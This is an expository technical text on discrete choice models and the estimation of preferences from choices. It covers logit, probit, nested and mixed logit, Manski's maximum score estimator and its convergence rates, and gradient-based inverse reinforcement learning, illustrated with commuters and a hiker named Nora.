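An observer who sees one choice per person cannot tell the two accounts apart. As McFadden pointed out in his 1976 survey, one person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes. Repeated choices by the same person could distinguish the two accounts. If a commuter's hidden tastes are fixed, she will take the same train every day as long as costs and times stay the same, whereas Luce's commuter will sometimes take the bus.

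### Why the average is smooth when each commuter is not

Each commuter always chooses the option with the highest utility, so her choice changes in a jump and has no slope that the observer can use. Suppose the only options are car and train, and let d be the train's advantage in the part of utility that the observer can calculate. A commuter whose hidden tastes favour the car by 0.7 switches to the train when d passes 0.7, and one whose hidden tastes favour the train by 1.2 switches when d passes −1.2. For a thousand commuters, the share taking the train is a staircase in d with a thousand small steps. If the hidden tastes have a continuous distribution, the steps merge into a curve whose slope at d is the density of commuters who switch at d.

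Smoothness therefore does not depend on the Gumbel distribution. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which gives the *probit* model. With two options, the probability is the cumulative normal curve from the first section's Stan example, which slopes upward everywhere. McFadden's survey also lists the Cauchy distribution, which gives 1/2 + arctan(d)/π, and the uniform distribution, which is a poor choice for gradient methods. If the switching points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the curve is a straight ramp with a corner at each end and is flat beyond them, so an observer who starts with a guess of 3 has no gradient to follow, just like one who assumes hard maximisation.

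With Gumbel noise, the integral has a simple formula for any number of options, which is not true of correlated normal noise. McFadden wrote in 1976 that computing the probabilities for correlated normal noise was easy for three options, took a lot of computation for four or five and was impractical for more. Steven Lerman and Charles Manski proposed in 1981 to estimate them by simulation. A program draws many sets of noise terms, finds the best option for each set and counts how often each option is best. But with a fixed collection of draws, the count again changes only in jumps as the utilities change, so this method loses the slope that the exact probit formula has.

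Machine learning researchers have used the same idea to estimate slopes for programs that return a single best answer, such as the shortest route through a road network. In *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020), Berthet and colleagues add random noise to the program's inputs, run it many times and average the answers. The program only has to find the best route for each draw, which helps when there may be far too many routes to list in a softmax formula. With normal noise, they can also estimate the slope from just the program's answers and the noise added, without differentiating the program. For the commuter with two options, let the noise be σZ, where Z is a standard normal draw. The probability of taking the train is the average of a variable that is 1 when d + σZ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope in d is the average of that variable times Z, divided by σ. The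 estimate is erratic when σ is small.

### How good is the best option?

The Gumbel distribution also gives a simple formula for how well commuters do on average. The best total utility is at most x only if every option's total is at most x. Multiplying those probabilities gives

exp(−exp(−β(x − L))), where L = (1/β) log Σ_j exp(βu_j)

This is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted right by L. The unshifted distribution has a mean of about 0.577/β, so the expected utility of the best option is about L + 0.577/β. L is the *log-sum-exp* function of the utilities, which transport economists call the log-sum. All the curvature in the log-likelihood of Tom's dinners also came from L.

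The slope in u_i of the average utility commuters get from their chosen option is exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j), the probability of choosing option i. Suppose the train becomes better by a tiny amount. People who already take the train gain that amount, while those who stay with the car or bus gain nothing. A few people switch to the train, but they were almost indifferent before, so they gain almost nothing from switching. The average gain is therefore the improvement times the share of people on the train. The same argument works for probit and other continuous noise.

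Suppose that β is 1 and that driving alone has a utility of 1, while sharing a car, the bus and the train each have a utility of 0. Then L is 1.744, and the train's probability is 0.175. Raising the train's utility by 0.1 raises L by 0.018, close to the 0.0175 expected from the slope. The ordinary maximum would stay at 1 until the train's utility passed the car's, and then start to rise, which creates a kink that L smooths out.

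L is at least the ordinary maximum of the utilities, m, and exceeds it by at most (log K)/β, where K is the number of options. This is because the sum inside the logarithm includes the term exp(βm), and none of its K terms is larger. The gap reaches its upper limit when all the options are equally good. For four options, that limit is 1.39 when β is 1 and 0.139 when β is 10.

### Fitting 22 weights

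Kenneth Train writes the utilities as u_i = Σ_k θ_k x_ik, where x_ik is an attribute of option i, such as minutes of walking, and θ_k is its weight. With β set to 1, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight on walking is the observed total of minutes walked minus the predicted total, again an observed quantity minus a predicted one. The curvature is again minus a variance, now the variance of walking time across the options, summed over commuters. For two different weights, the mixed second derivative is minus the covariance of their attributes, also summed over commuters.

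Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this table of variances and covariances. For 22 weights the table has 253 different entries, which the program can compute from the probabilities it already needs for the gradient. Newton's method takes more work per step than gradient ascent but needs far fewer steps, largely because it is unaffected by units. The weight on cars per driver is 5.00 for someone driving alone, while a weight on family income is −0.0000572, because the survey measured income in dollars. In gradient ascent, a step size small enough to keep the income weight from overshooting would hardly move the car weight. With Newton's method, measuring income in thousands of dollars would multiply its weight by 1,000 but leave the predicted probabilities after each step unchanged.

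Concavity ensures that a Newton step always points uphill, though it can go too far. For Tom's ten dinners, the slope at a utility difference of 4 is −1.82, but the curvature is only −0.18 because the probability is nearly flat there. A Newton step from 4 takes the guess to −6.3, and the next one would take it past 400. A program can prevent this by halving any step that lowers the log-likelihood. Here it would halve the first step twice, reaching 1.42, close to the answer of 1.386.

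At the maximum, the inverse of the table also gives the standard errors. Train's estimate for walking time is 5.28 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If utility is not linear in the unknowns, the curvature of the log-likelihood contains another term, in which the gaps between observed and predicted choices multiply the curvature of the utility. This term can have either sign, so a Newton step may point downhill and the log-likelihood may have several peaks.

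### A red bus and a blue bus

The constant ratios in Luce's axiom are known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. They made the BART forecast possible, because Train could add the new options without estimating anything else. They also let researchers estimate weights from a subset of the options. But Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the ratios can be badly wrong when two options are similar.

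Suppose commuters can drive or take a red bus, both options have a utility of 0, and half the commuters choose each. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive, with a quarter on each kind of bus. But the softmax formula now has three equal terms, so it gives each option a third. It predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus because of the paint. With β at 1, the log-sum also rises from 0.69 to 1.10, as if the paint had made commuters better off.

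The mistake comes from drawing a separate noise term for each colour. Someone who dislikes buses for reasons the survey missed will dislike both of them, but independent draws give her a second chance to like one. The same mistake misleads an observer who infers utilities from choices. Painting the buses changes nobody's tastes, yet if people split in the sensible way, the softmax estimate of the car's advantage over each bus rises from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

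Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden dealt with this by grouping similar options, in what they called the *nested logit*. With β at 1, the group of buses has the value

V = τ log(exp(u_red/τ) + exp(u_blue/τ))

where τ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more similar the buses are. V is the log-sum of the two buses at a precision of 1/τ. The softmax rule applies to the choice between the car, at u_car, and the group, at V, and then again, with precision 1/τ, to the choice of a bus.

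| τ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.259 |

The nested logit still has a formula that an observer can differentiate by hand. For any fixed τ in this range, its log-likelihood is concave in the utilities. But the observer usually has to estimate τ along with the weights, and the log-likelihood may not be concave in τ and the weights jointly.

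Train tested whether similarity between the buses and BART explained the poor forecast. The ordinary model had predicted 37% too many users of public transport. A model in which commuters first chose between car, shared car and public transport, with a log-sum representing public transport, still predicted 22% too many, and one that represented public transport by its most probable option predicted 35% too many. Similarity was therefore at most part of the problem. Train found two other likely causes. When he refitted the model to choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was well below the zero he had assumed, which suggests that this option had some drawback the survey had not measured. The walking times for 1975 were also probably too short, because they came from a plan for the 1980 bus network, which included lines that did not yet exist.

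The *mixed logit* lets people have different weights. Suppose that half the commuters value any bus at 5 more than the car, and the other half at 5 less, and that each person follows the softmax rule. With one bus, half of all commuters drive. With two, 0.3% of the people who like buses drive and 98.7% of those who dislike them do, so 49.5% drive overall. Adding a bus that differs only in its paint therefore has almost no effect on how many people drive. This is possible because the ratio between the probabilities of driving and taking the first bus stays constant for each person but not for the population. The Nobel Prize background paper cites a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random-utility model as closely as one likes.

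If the weights vary continuously across the population, the average choice probability usually has no closed form. A program can approximate it by drawing a few hundred sets of weights, applying the softmax rule to each and averaging the resulting probabilities. This average is smooth in the unknowns even with few draws, because each probability in it is smooth. The simple probit simulation counts winners instead, so its estimate is not smooth.

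The log-likelihood of a mixed logit may not be concave. Suppose an observer knows there are two equally large groups of commuters and wants to estimate how much each values buses relative to the car. Values of 5 and −5 fit the choices just described, and −5 and 5 fit equally well, since the groups differ only in their tastes. Halfway between these answers, both groups value buses at 0. The model then predicts that a third of the commuters drive when there are two kinds of bus, which fits much worse. A concave function cannot dip like this between two equally high points. Swapping the groups doesn't matter here, but a mixed logit can also have peaks of different heights, so a careful observer runs the search from several starting points.

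Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, returned to Thurstone's normal noise and allowed the noise terms for similar options to be correlated. A commuter who dislikes the red bus for reasons the model doesn't include then probably dislikes the blue one too. They presented what they considered a feasible way to compute the probabilities, but McFadden had doubted in 1976 that advanced numerical methods would make the probit practical for many options.

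## Commuters again, without the softmax assumption

Fitting a logit or a probit requires assuming a particular distribution for the hidden part of commuters' utilities. In 1975 Charles Manski proposed an estimator that needs a much weaker assumption. It predicts that every commuter takes the option with the higher calculated utility, and finds the weights that make the most predictions correct. The number of correct predictions is the *score*, so economists call the method *maximum score*.

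Suppose driving saves a commuter t minutes compared with the bus and costs c dollars more. If a minute is worth w dollars, the calculated advantage of driving is wt − c. She drives if wt − c + ε is at least zero, where ε is again the hidden part. Manski assumes only that the median of ε is zero for every combination of t and c. So more than half of the commuters offered a given trip drive when the calculated advantage is positive, and fewer than half do when it is negative.

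Suppose 100 commuters are offered the same trip and 60 of them drive. Predicting "car" for all of them gets 60 right, and predicting "bus" gets 40. The true w predicts the majority choice for every trip, so with unlimited data no other value can get more predictions right. This holds whatever the shape of ε's distribution, even if its spread differs from trip to trip (called *heteroskedasticity* in economics). The precision β doesn't affect the score either, because multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes no prediction.

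In return, the observer gives up estimates of the choice probabilities. This method does not distinguish a 51% majority from a 99% majority, so McFadden's team could not have used it to forecast a railway's share of trips.

### Five commuters

The third column of this table gives the value of a minute at which driving and the bus would be equally good.

| Commuter | Minutes saved, extra cost | Break-even w | Choice | Correct if w is |
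|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, $2 | 0.10 | car | above 0.10 |
| 2 | 15, $2 | 0.133 | bus | below 0.133 |
| 3 | 10, $2 | 0.20 | bus | below 0.20 |
| 4 | 20, $5 | 0.25 | car | above 0.25 |
| 5 | 20, $6 | 0.30 | bus | below 0.30 |

No value of w predicts all five choices correctly. The score is 3 below 0.10, 4 between 0.10 and 0.133, 3 from there to 0.20, 2 between 0.20 and 0.25, and 3 again between 0.25 and 0.30. Any w between 0.10 and 0.133 is therefore a maximum score estimate, which puts the value of an hour between $6 and $8. Because the score is flat between jumps, an observer who started at 0.27 and tried nearby values would find nothing better and might stop there.

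Now suppose the observer uses softmax with a precision of 1 per dollar. As with Train's weights, the best estimate makes the predicted total equal the observed total, which here is the number of minutes that drivers saved. Commuters 1 and 4 together saved 40 minutes, and the predicted total is also 40 when w is 0.194, or $11.65 an hour. The likelihood has no other maximum, and the estimate of w has a standard error of about 0.066.

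At 0.194, the better option by calculated utility matches only three of the five choices. To see why softmax still prefers it, compare the probabilities it gives to the observed choices there and at 0.117, the middle of the best-scoring interval:

| Commuter | Probability at w = 0.117 | Probability at w = 0.194 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2 (bus) | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 3 (bus) | 0.70 | 0.51 |
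| 4 (car) | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 5 (bus) | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Commuter 4 paid $5 to save 20 minutes. With w at $0.117 a minute, that time was worth only $2.33, so driving was a mistake that cost her $2.67. The score counts it as one wrong prediction, like any other, but it contributes −2.73 to the total log-likelihood of −4.24. Raising w to $0.194 makes her choice almost four times as probable and commuter 2's about half as probable, and the total improves to −3.57.

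If commuter 4 had paid $10 for the same 20 minutes, the best-scoring interval would not move, but the softmax estimate would rise to 0.226. Which result is better depends on why she drove. If she had injured her knee and could not walk to the bus stop, the amount she paid shows little about the value of her time and should not affect the estimate. But if people make large mistakes less often than small ones, the amount is evidence about w that the score does not use.

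Observing more commuters offered the same five trips would not narrow the interval between 0.10 and 0.133, because the break-even values would not change. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) therefore assumes that at least one attribute varies continuously. An exact tie causes a different problem. If w were exactly 0.20, commuters offered trip 3 would split evenly, and the estimate would fall above or below 0.20 depending on which option slightly more of the sampled commuters happened to choose. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proposes an estimator that is consistent in cases where maximum score is not, meaning it approaches the right answer as the data grow.

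### Why the error shrinks with the cube root

Even when the trips vary continuously, maximum score converges slowly. Suppose n commuters have many different break-even values, and the observer's guess is a small distance δ from the true w. The wrong guess changes the predictions only for commuters whose break-even values lie between the guess and w, and their share is proportional to δ. These commuters are nearly indifferent, so the majority among them has a margin that is also proportional to δ. The average score therefore falls by an amount proportional to δ².

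Chance can hide this fall in the average score. The wrong guess changes about nδ predictions, each almost a coin toss, so chance moves the average score by about √(δ/n). The observer can tell the guess from the truth only when the fall, which is about δ², is larger than √(δ/n). This happens when δ is larger than about n^(−1/3).

With softmax, the average log-likelihood also falls in proportion to δ². But each commuter's log-probability changes only in proportion to δ, so chance shifts the average by about δ/√n. The fall and the chance shift are equal when δ is about n^(−1/2). The faster rate comes from the smoothness of the choice probabilities. Under the hard rule, a tiny change in w leaves most commuters' contributions unchanged and moves a few by a whole point, which adds far more noise than changing every contribution slightly.

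An observer needs four times as many commuters to halve the error with logit, and eight times as many with maximum score. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rates in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, using simulations with two attributes. They measured the error as the angle between the estimated and true weights. One of their smooth criteria is the log-likelihood of a logit.

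| Typical error | 250 choices | 1,000 choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 21.4° | 13.9° | 0.65 |
| Logit | 11.6° | 5.8° | 0.50 |

The theoretical ratios are 0.63 and 0.50. If the cube-root rate continued, maximum score would need about 14,000 choices to be as accurate as logit is with 1,000. But the simulated noise was logistic, so logit's assumptions were exactly right.

The errors of maximum score also don't follow a normal distribution in large samples. Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that they behave like the location of the highest point of a random curve, whose shape depends on features of the noise that the observer doesn't know. The observer can't get standard errors from the curvature of the score, because it is zero wherever it exists. The ordinary bootstrap, in which the observer redraws the sample many times and measures how much the estimate varies, doesn't help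 either. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) notes that it can behave erratically in cube-root problems.

Modified versions of the bootstrap do work, such as the one in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017). *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process* (2025) supports several of these procedures by proving that the limiting distribution has no jumps. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) shows that the limit can also be normal if commuters share shocks in more than one way, for example with neighbours and with colleagues. The shared shocks can then dominate the sampling error, and their effect on the average score is smooth in the weights. Where that effect vanishes, the cube-root limit can apply again.

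### Searching without a slope

With one unknown, an observer can sort the break-even values and compute the score in each gap. With several weights, each commuter's break-even points form a plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and the planes cut the space of weights into regions of constant score. With 842 commuters and four unknown weights, the planes can create about 21 billion regions. Chen and Lee (2016), in *Best Subset Binary Prediction*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of weights grows.

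Florios and Skouras (2008), in *Exact computation of max weighted score estimators*, turned the search into a *mixed-integer program*, a type of problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Every commuter gets a variable z, which may equal 1 only if the weights predict her choice correctly, and the program maximises the sum of the z's. For commuter 4, with w limited to values between 0 and 1, the constraint is

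5 − 20w ≤ 5(1 − z_4)

If z_4 is 1, this requires w to be at least 0.25. If z_4 is 0, every allowed value of w satisfies it.

The solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. For the five commuters, the largest possible sum is then 4.80, at a w of 0.25. The true score is a whole number, so it can't exceed 4. Next, the solver sets z_4 to 0 and finds a w between 0.10 and 0.133 that gets the other four right, which proves that 4 is the maximum. In larger problems, the solver repeats this splitting many times and drops any branch whose upper limit is no better than a score it has already found.

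Florios and Skouras applied the method to a survey of 842 people in Washington, D.C., from the late 1960s, which recorded whether each person travelled to work by car or public transport. The attributes are the difference in cost, the number of cars in the household, and the differences in time spent inside and outside a vehicle. According to Chen and Lee, the original computation took 10.5 hours. GAMS's *Computation of Horowitz's work-trip mode choice model estimates* gives the full program for a commercial optimisation package.

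Chen and Lee later needed less than five minutes, thanks to faster hardware, better solvers and the use of a logit model. They used the logit's fitted probabilities to find a plausible range for each weight, which reduced the search region to 0.64% of its original volume. This shortcut can miss the true maximum, but in their simulations it did so in at most 7% of runs and lowered the average score by at most about 0.02.

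They solved the full problem several times, with different formulations and starting regions. In these estimates every attribute has a standard deviation of 1 and the weight on cost is fixed at 1:

| | First solution | Second solution | Third solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 4.80 | 4.83 | 4.93 |
| Cars in household | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Time outside vehicle | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Time inside vehicle | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
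| Correct predictions | 765 | 765 | 765 |

All three solutions are exact maxima, because the score is flat at its maximum. The weight on time inside the vehicle can differ by more than half without changing the number of correct predictions. Leaving out either time variable lowers the score only to 763, and leaving out both lowers it to 756. Car ownership clearly matters for predicting these commuters' choices, but we can learn little from the score about how they value their time.

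Economists had previously estimated the same model with approximate searches, which could stop at a local maximum that wasn't the global one. Florios and Skouras report that the exact estimates lead to a different economic interpretation of the data.

### Putting the slope back

Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced each jump in the score with a smooth curve. With the cumulative normal curve Φ, a commuter who drives contributes Φ((wt − c)/h), and one who takes the bus contributes Φ(−(wt − c)/h). The *bandwidth* h, measured here in dollars, sets how gradually each contribution changes between 0 and 1. If h is very small, the curve nearly jumps again, and if h is large, good and bad values of w get almost the same score. The observer reduces h as the sample grows.

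For the five commuters and an h of $0.50, the smoothed score is highest at a w of 0.117, inside the best-scoring interval. Gradient ascent can now move through stretches that used to be flat. But the score still has a lower peak at 0.271, and an observer who starts at 0.25 will end up there. Smoothing doesn't make the score concave, so the search needs several starting points.

If the observer used the logistic curve instead of Φ, each commuter's contribution to the smoothed score would be the softmax probability of her choice at a precision of 1/h. The smoothed score would then add up these probabilities, while the log-likelihood adds up their logarithms. Because a probability cannot fall below 0, a single strange choice can lower the smoothed score by at most one point, but it can lower the log-likelihood without limit. This cap protects the estimate from commuters like the one with the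 injured knee, and it also allows the lower peaks to remain.

*Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) gives the rate for the normal curve as n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many commuters. If the distribution of the noise is smoother, a suitable curve brings the rate closer to logit's n^(−1/2), but the rate never reaches it. Horowitz's rate is the fastest possible under his assumptions. The estimation errors are also normally distributed in large samples, so the observer can calculate ordinary standard errors.

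### When the noise differs between trips

In the example that most favours maximum score, the precision varies between trips. Suppose that every commuter values a minute at $0.20, and that an observer has unlimited data on two trips. On the first, driving saves 20 minutes for $2, so its calculated advantage is $2. On the second, it saves 10 minutes for $4, so it is $2 worse than the bus. The precision is 1 per dollar on the first trip but only 0.25 on the second, perhaps because the quality of the bus service varies more there. As a result, 88% of commuters drive on the first trip and 38% on the second.

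A logit with a single precision matches both percentages exactly only if w is 0.30 and the precision is 0.5. This w is too high because a single precision cannot account for the difference in noise between the two trips. On a third trip that saves 20 minutes for $5, the fitted logit predicts that 62% will drive. With the true w of 0.20 and a precision of 1 on that trip, 27% do. Refitting the logit to equal numbers of commuters on all three trips gives a w of 0.22, and more data on the same trips will not bring the estimate to 0.20.

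With the first two trips, maximum score estimation shows only that w is between 0.10 and 0.40, and the third trip lowers the upper limit to 0.25. Trips with break-even values closer to 0.20 would narrow the range further, whatever their precision. An observer who knew which trips were noisier could also fit a logit with a separate precision for the 10-minute trip. This logit would recover 0.20 exactly from the three trips above and would still have a gradient.

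Horowitz (1993), in *Semiparametric Estimation of a Work-Trip Mode Choice Model*, used the Washington survey to test how much freedom the noise needs. He compared four models, two of which his tests rejected:

| Model | What it assumes about the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probit with fixed weights | Normal, with the same spread for everyone | Rejected |
| Single-index model | Any shape, but the probability of driving depends only on the calculated utility | Rejected |
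| Probit with random weights | Normal, with weights that vary between people | Not rejected |
| Maximum score, plain and smoothed | Median of zero, with any spread | Not rejected |

A single-index model can fit a curve of any shape, so the second rejection suggests that the ordinary probit had another problem besides the wrong shape. The noise probably also varied with the attributes. Random weights produce this variation because, if commuters value a minute differently, their choices vary more on trips that save more minutes. A smooth model was therefore flexible enough for these data once it allowed for differences between people.

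*Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) reanalyses the same survey without assuming that the weights are normally distributed. It leaves out time inside the vehicle because earlier work, including Horowitz's, had found no significant effect. The exact maximum score solutions also determined the weight on this time least precisely.

Liu and colleagues prove that logit can also recover the ratios of the weights, at the n^(−1/2) rate, when it assumes the wrong noise distribution. The result depends on two main conditions. The probability of choosing an option must depend on the attributes only through the calculated utility, and the attributes must have a suitable joint distribution, such as the multivariate normal. The first condition is the single-index assumption that Horowitz's tests rejected in Washington, and the two-trip example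 violates it too.

The hard comparison is therefore worth using when the noise differs between people or situations in ways the observer cannot model well, the sample is large, and the observer needs only the trade-offs between attributes. Even then, Horowitz's smoothed version is usually better. It keeps Manski's weak assumption about the median and requires only some additional smoothness in the noise to converge faster and give ordinary standard errors.

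## Grid worlds and a sailing boat: taking gradients through an optimal plan

A hiker's choice at a fork, unlike a commuter's choice that is over when she gets to work, also decides which forks she will reach later, so an observer who wants to infer her tastes has to work out what she was planning. Suppose Nora comes to a fork where she can turn back to a hut, worth 2 to her, or walk on to a second fork. From there she can go to a summit, also worth 2, or to a lake, whose value θ the observer doesn't know. Nora multiplies a reward by 0.9, the *discount factor* γ, for every step she has to wait for it.

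Walking on has no reward of its own, so its action value is

Q*(first fork, walk on) = 0.9 × max(θ, 2)

where the star means that Nora follows the best plan afterwards. If she never makes mistakes and the observer sees her walk to the lake, then θ is at least 2, because she passed up the summit, and 0.9θ is at least 2, because she passed up the hut. So θ is at least 2.22, and her hike gives no upper limit.

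### Experts who never make mistakes

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found all the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. (A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.) Let R be the list of rewards for the states and P_a the table of probabilities that action a leads from one state to another. If we label the expert's action in every state a₁, her policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

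(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to someone who acts as the expert does. The inequality therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it in a few lines from the definition of an optimal policy. The inequality is linear in the unknown rewards because the expert's behaviour already fixes the plan.

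A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these inequalities, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore look for the rewards that maximize how much better the expert's action is than the next best one, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. They also limit the size of each reward, and they solve the problem with a linear program.

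Suppose the rewards of Nora's three destinations are unknown but lie between −1 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the best answer is 1 for the lake and −1 for both the hut and the summit. With λ at 1.5, it is 1 for the lake and 0 for the other two. With λ at 2, it is 0 for all three. Nora behaves the same way in each case, so the differences come from the penalty.

More data on the same forks would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For example, we could add 0.9 to Nora's reward for walking on and subtract 1 from both the lake and the summit. Discounting makes these changes cancel, so every plan that starts at the first fork keeps its value relative to the others.

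Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed only for behaviour as good as the expert's. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. A policy's total reward is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations earns as much as she does, whatever the weights are. To find one, their program does the following:

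1. It picks any policy and computes its feature expectations.
2. It finds the weights, within a limit on their size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, it stops. Otherwise it finds the best policy for these weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

Nora's features are the hut, the summit and the lake, and her feature expectations are 0, 0 and 0.9. If the program starts with a policy that turns back to the hut, its first weights are −0.74, 0 and 0.67. The best policy for these weights walks to the lake, which matches her feature expectations exactly, so the program stops. It has copied her behaviour, but its weights put the hut far below the summit, while she values them equally. Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true reward.

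They tested it on a grid of 128 × 128 squares with 64 features, one for each block of 16 × 16 squares, and a discount factor of 0.99. The largest possible total reward is 100. By their formula, about 100,000 recorded trajectories are enough, even in the worst case, to guarantee with 95% probability a total within 10 of the expert's.

### A slope without softmax

If Nora hard-maximises, the likelihood of her choice is 0 for every θ below 2.22 and 1 for every θ above it, the same kind of step as Jules's. But the observer can compare her plan with the best competing plan instead of checking whether a guess at θ predicts her choice. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) makes this comparison and requires the expert's plan to be better by a margin.

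If the margin is 1, the observer's loss for a guess θ is the largest total that any plan can reach, with 1 added to every plan except Nora's, minus the total for Nora's plan. Turning back scores 3, going to the summit scores 2.8 and going to the lake scores 0.9θ, so the loss is

max(3, 0.9θ) − 0.9θ

This loss falls at a constant rate of 0.9 until the guess reaches 3.33, and is zero above that. An observer who guesses 1 now knows to raise the guess, even though Nora is a hard-maximising agent and nobody has assumed a softmax rule. The margin also rules out the all-zero reward when the observer doesn't know the hut's and summit's values either, because without the margin that reward would have a loss of zero.

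The graph has a kink at 3.33. Any line through that point with a slope between −0.9 and 0 stays on or below the graph, and each such slope is a *subgradient*. The subgradient method uses any one of them in place of the gradient. A single step may raise the loss, so the step size has to shrink over time. In general, a subgradient for the weights is the feature totals of the best competing plan minus those of the expert's plan, so the program needs only a planner that can find the best competitor. Ratliff and colleagues used fast existing planners to learn routes for outdoor mobile robots. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007) applied the same approach to other problems whose answers have many parts.

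This loss makes little use of how often the expert makes each choice. If Nora went to the lake on six of ten hikes and to the hut on the other four, the total loss would be lowest at 3.33. If she went to the lake on nine, the lowest point would be the same, because it comes from the margin of 1. A softmax estimate would be higher for nine hikes than for six.

### A smooth choice on top of an optimal plan

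Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, tried to match the expert's policy directly, and used softmax to make the mismatch differentiable. For each guess of the reward weights θ, their program solves the planning problem to get Q*. It then applies the softmax rule to Q*, which gives a policy π_θ, and compares this policy with the expert's observed one, π_E, using a squared error:

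J(θ) = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a (π_θ(a | s) − π_E(a | s))²

where μ(s) is the share of the expert's time spent in state s. The observer wants to know how J changes with each weight θ_k. J depends on the policy, the policy depends on Q*, and Q* depends on θ, so the chain rule multiplies three slopes. The slope of a squared error is simple, and the slope of the policy is the softmax derivative from Tom's dinners, with action values in place of utilities:

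∂π_θ(a | s)/∂θ_k = βπ_θ(a | s) [∂Q*(s, a)/∂θ_k − Σ_b π_θ(b | s) ∂Q*(s, b)/∂θ_k]

An action becomes more probable if its value rises faster than the average value of the actions in that state.

The slope of Q* remains. Let D_k(s, a) stand for ∂Q*(s, a)/∂θ_k. Neu and Szepesvári show that it almost always satisfies

D_k(s, a) = ∂r(s, a)/∂θ_k + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) D_k(s′, a*(s′))

where r is the reward and a*(s′) is a best action in the next state. This has the same form as the equation for the action values of a fixed policy, with the slope of the reward in place of the reward. A program that can evaluate a policy can therefore compute these slopes with the same routine, once for each weight. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the reward is just the feature, and D_k is the discounted total of feature k under the best plan. These are the feature expectations of Abbeel and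 Ng, counted from each state and action.

The equation holds the plan fixed, although changing θ could change the plan. If each action in the plan is strictly best, it remains best after a small enough change in θ, so the plan stays the same.

Nora's example uses a precision of 1 and a guess of θ = 2.5 for the lake. At the second fork, the slope D is 1 for the lake and 0 for the summit. Because the lake is the best action there, D for walking on from the first fork is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The softmax probabilities of her observed choices are 0.562 for walking on and 0.622 for the lake, and they rise with θ at rates of 0.222 and 0.235, respectively. J is 0.334 and its slope is −0.371, so a descent step of size 1 raises the guess to 2.87.

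Nora always went to the lake, so J keeps falling as θ rises. As with Jules's single choice, the guess grows without limit, and its final value depends on when the program stops. This didn't matter to Neu and Szepesvári because they computed the optimal policy for the reward they found, and that policy stays the same when every reward doubles.

### The kink that remains

The softmax formula smooths Nora's choice at each fork, but the plan behind that choice still contains a hard maximum:

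| Guess for θ | Q* of walking on | Slope of Q* | Probability of walking on | Probability of the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0 on the left, 0.9 on the right | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

At a θ of 2 the lake and the summit tie, and the slope of J jumps from −0.250 to −0.495. Below 2, Nora plans to go to the summit, so the lake's value has no effect on her first choice. An observer who guessed 1.5 and had seen only the first fork would get a gradient of zero, even though the choice rule is softmax. Planning with a smooth maximum would remove both the kink and this flat stretch.

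Neu and Szepesvári prove that such kinks are rare. Suppose that changing θ by a small amount δ changes no reward by more than Rδ. With one step left to go, the action values also change by at most Rδ. With two steps left, they change by at most Rδ for the present reward plus γRδ for the next one, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changes most. Continuing this way, the total change is at most

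(R + γR + γ²R + …)δ = Rδ/(1 − γ)

A function is *Lipschitz* if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero, so a guess drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being a point where the function is not differentiable.

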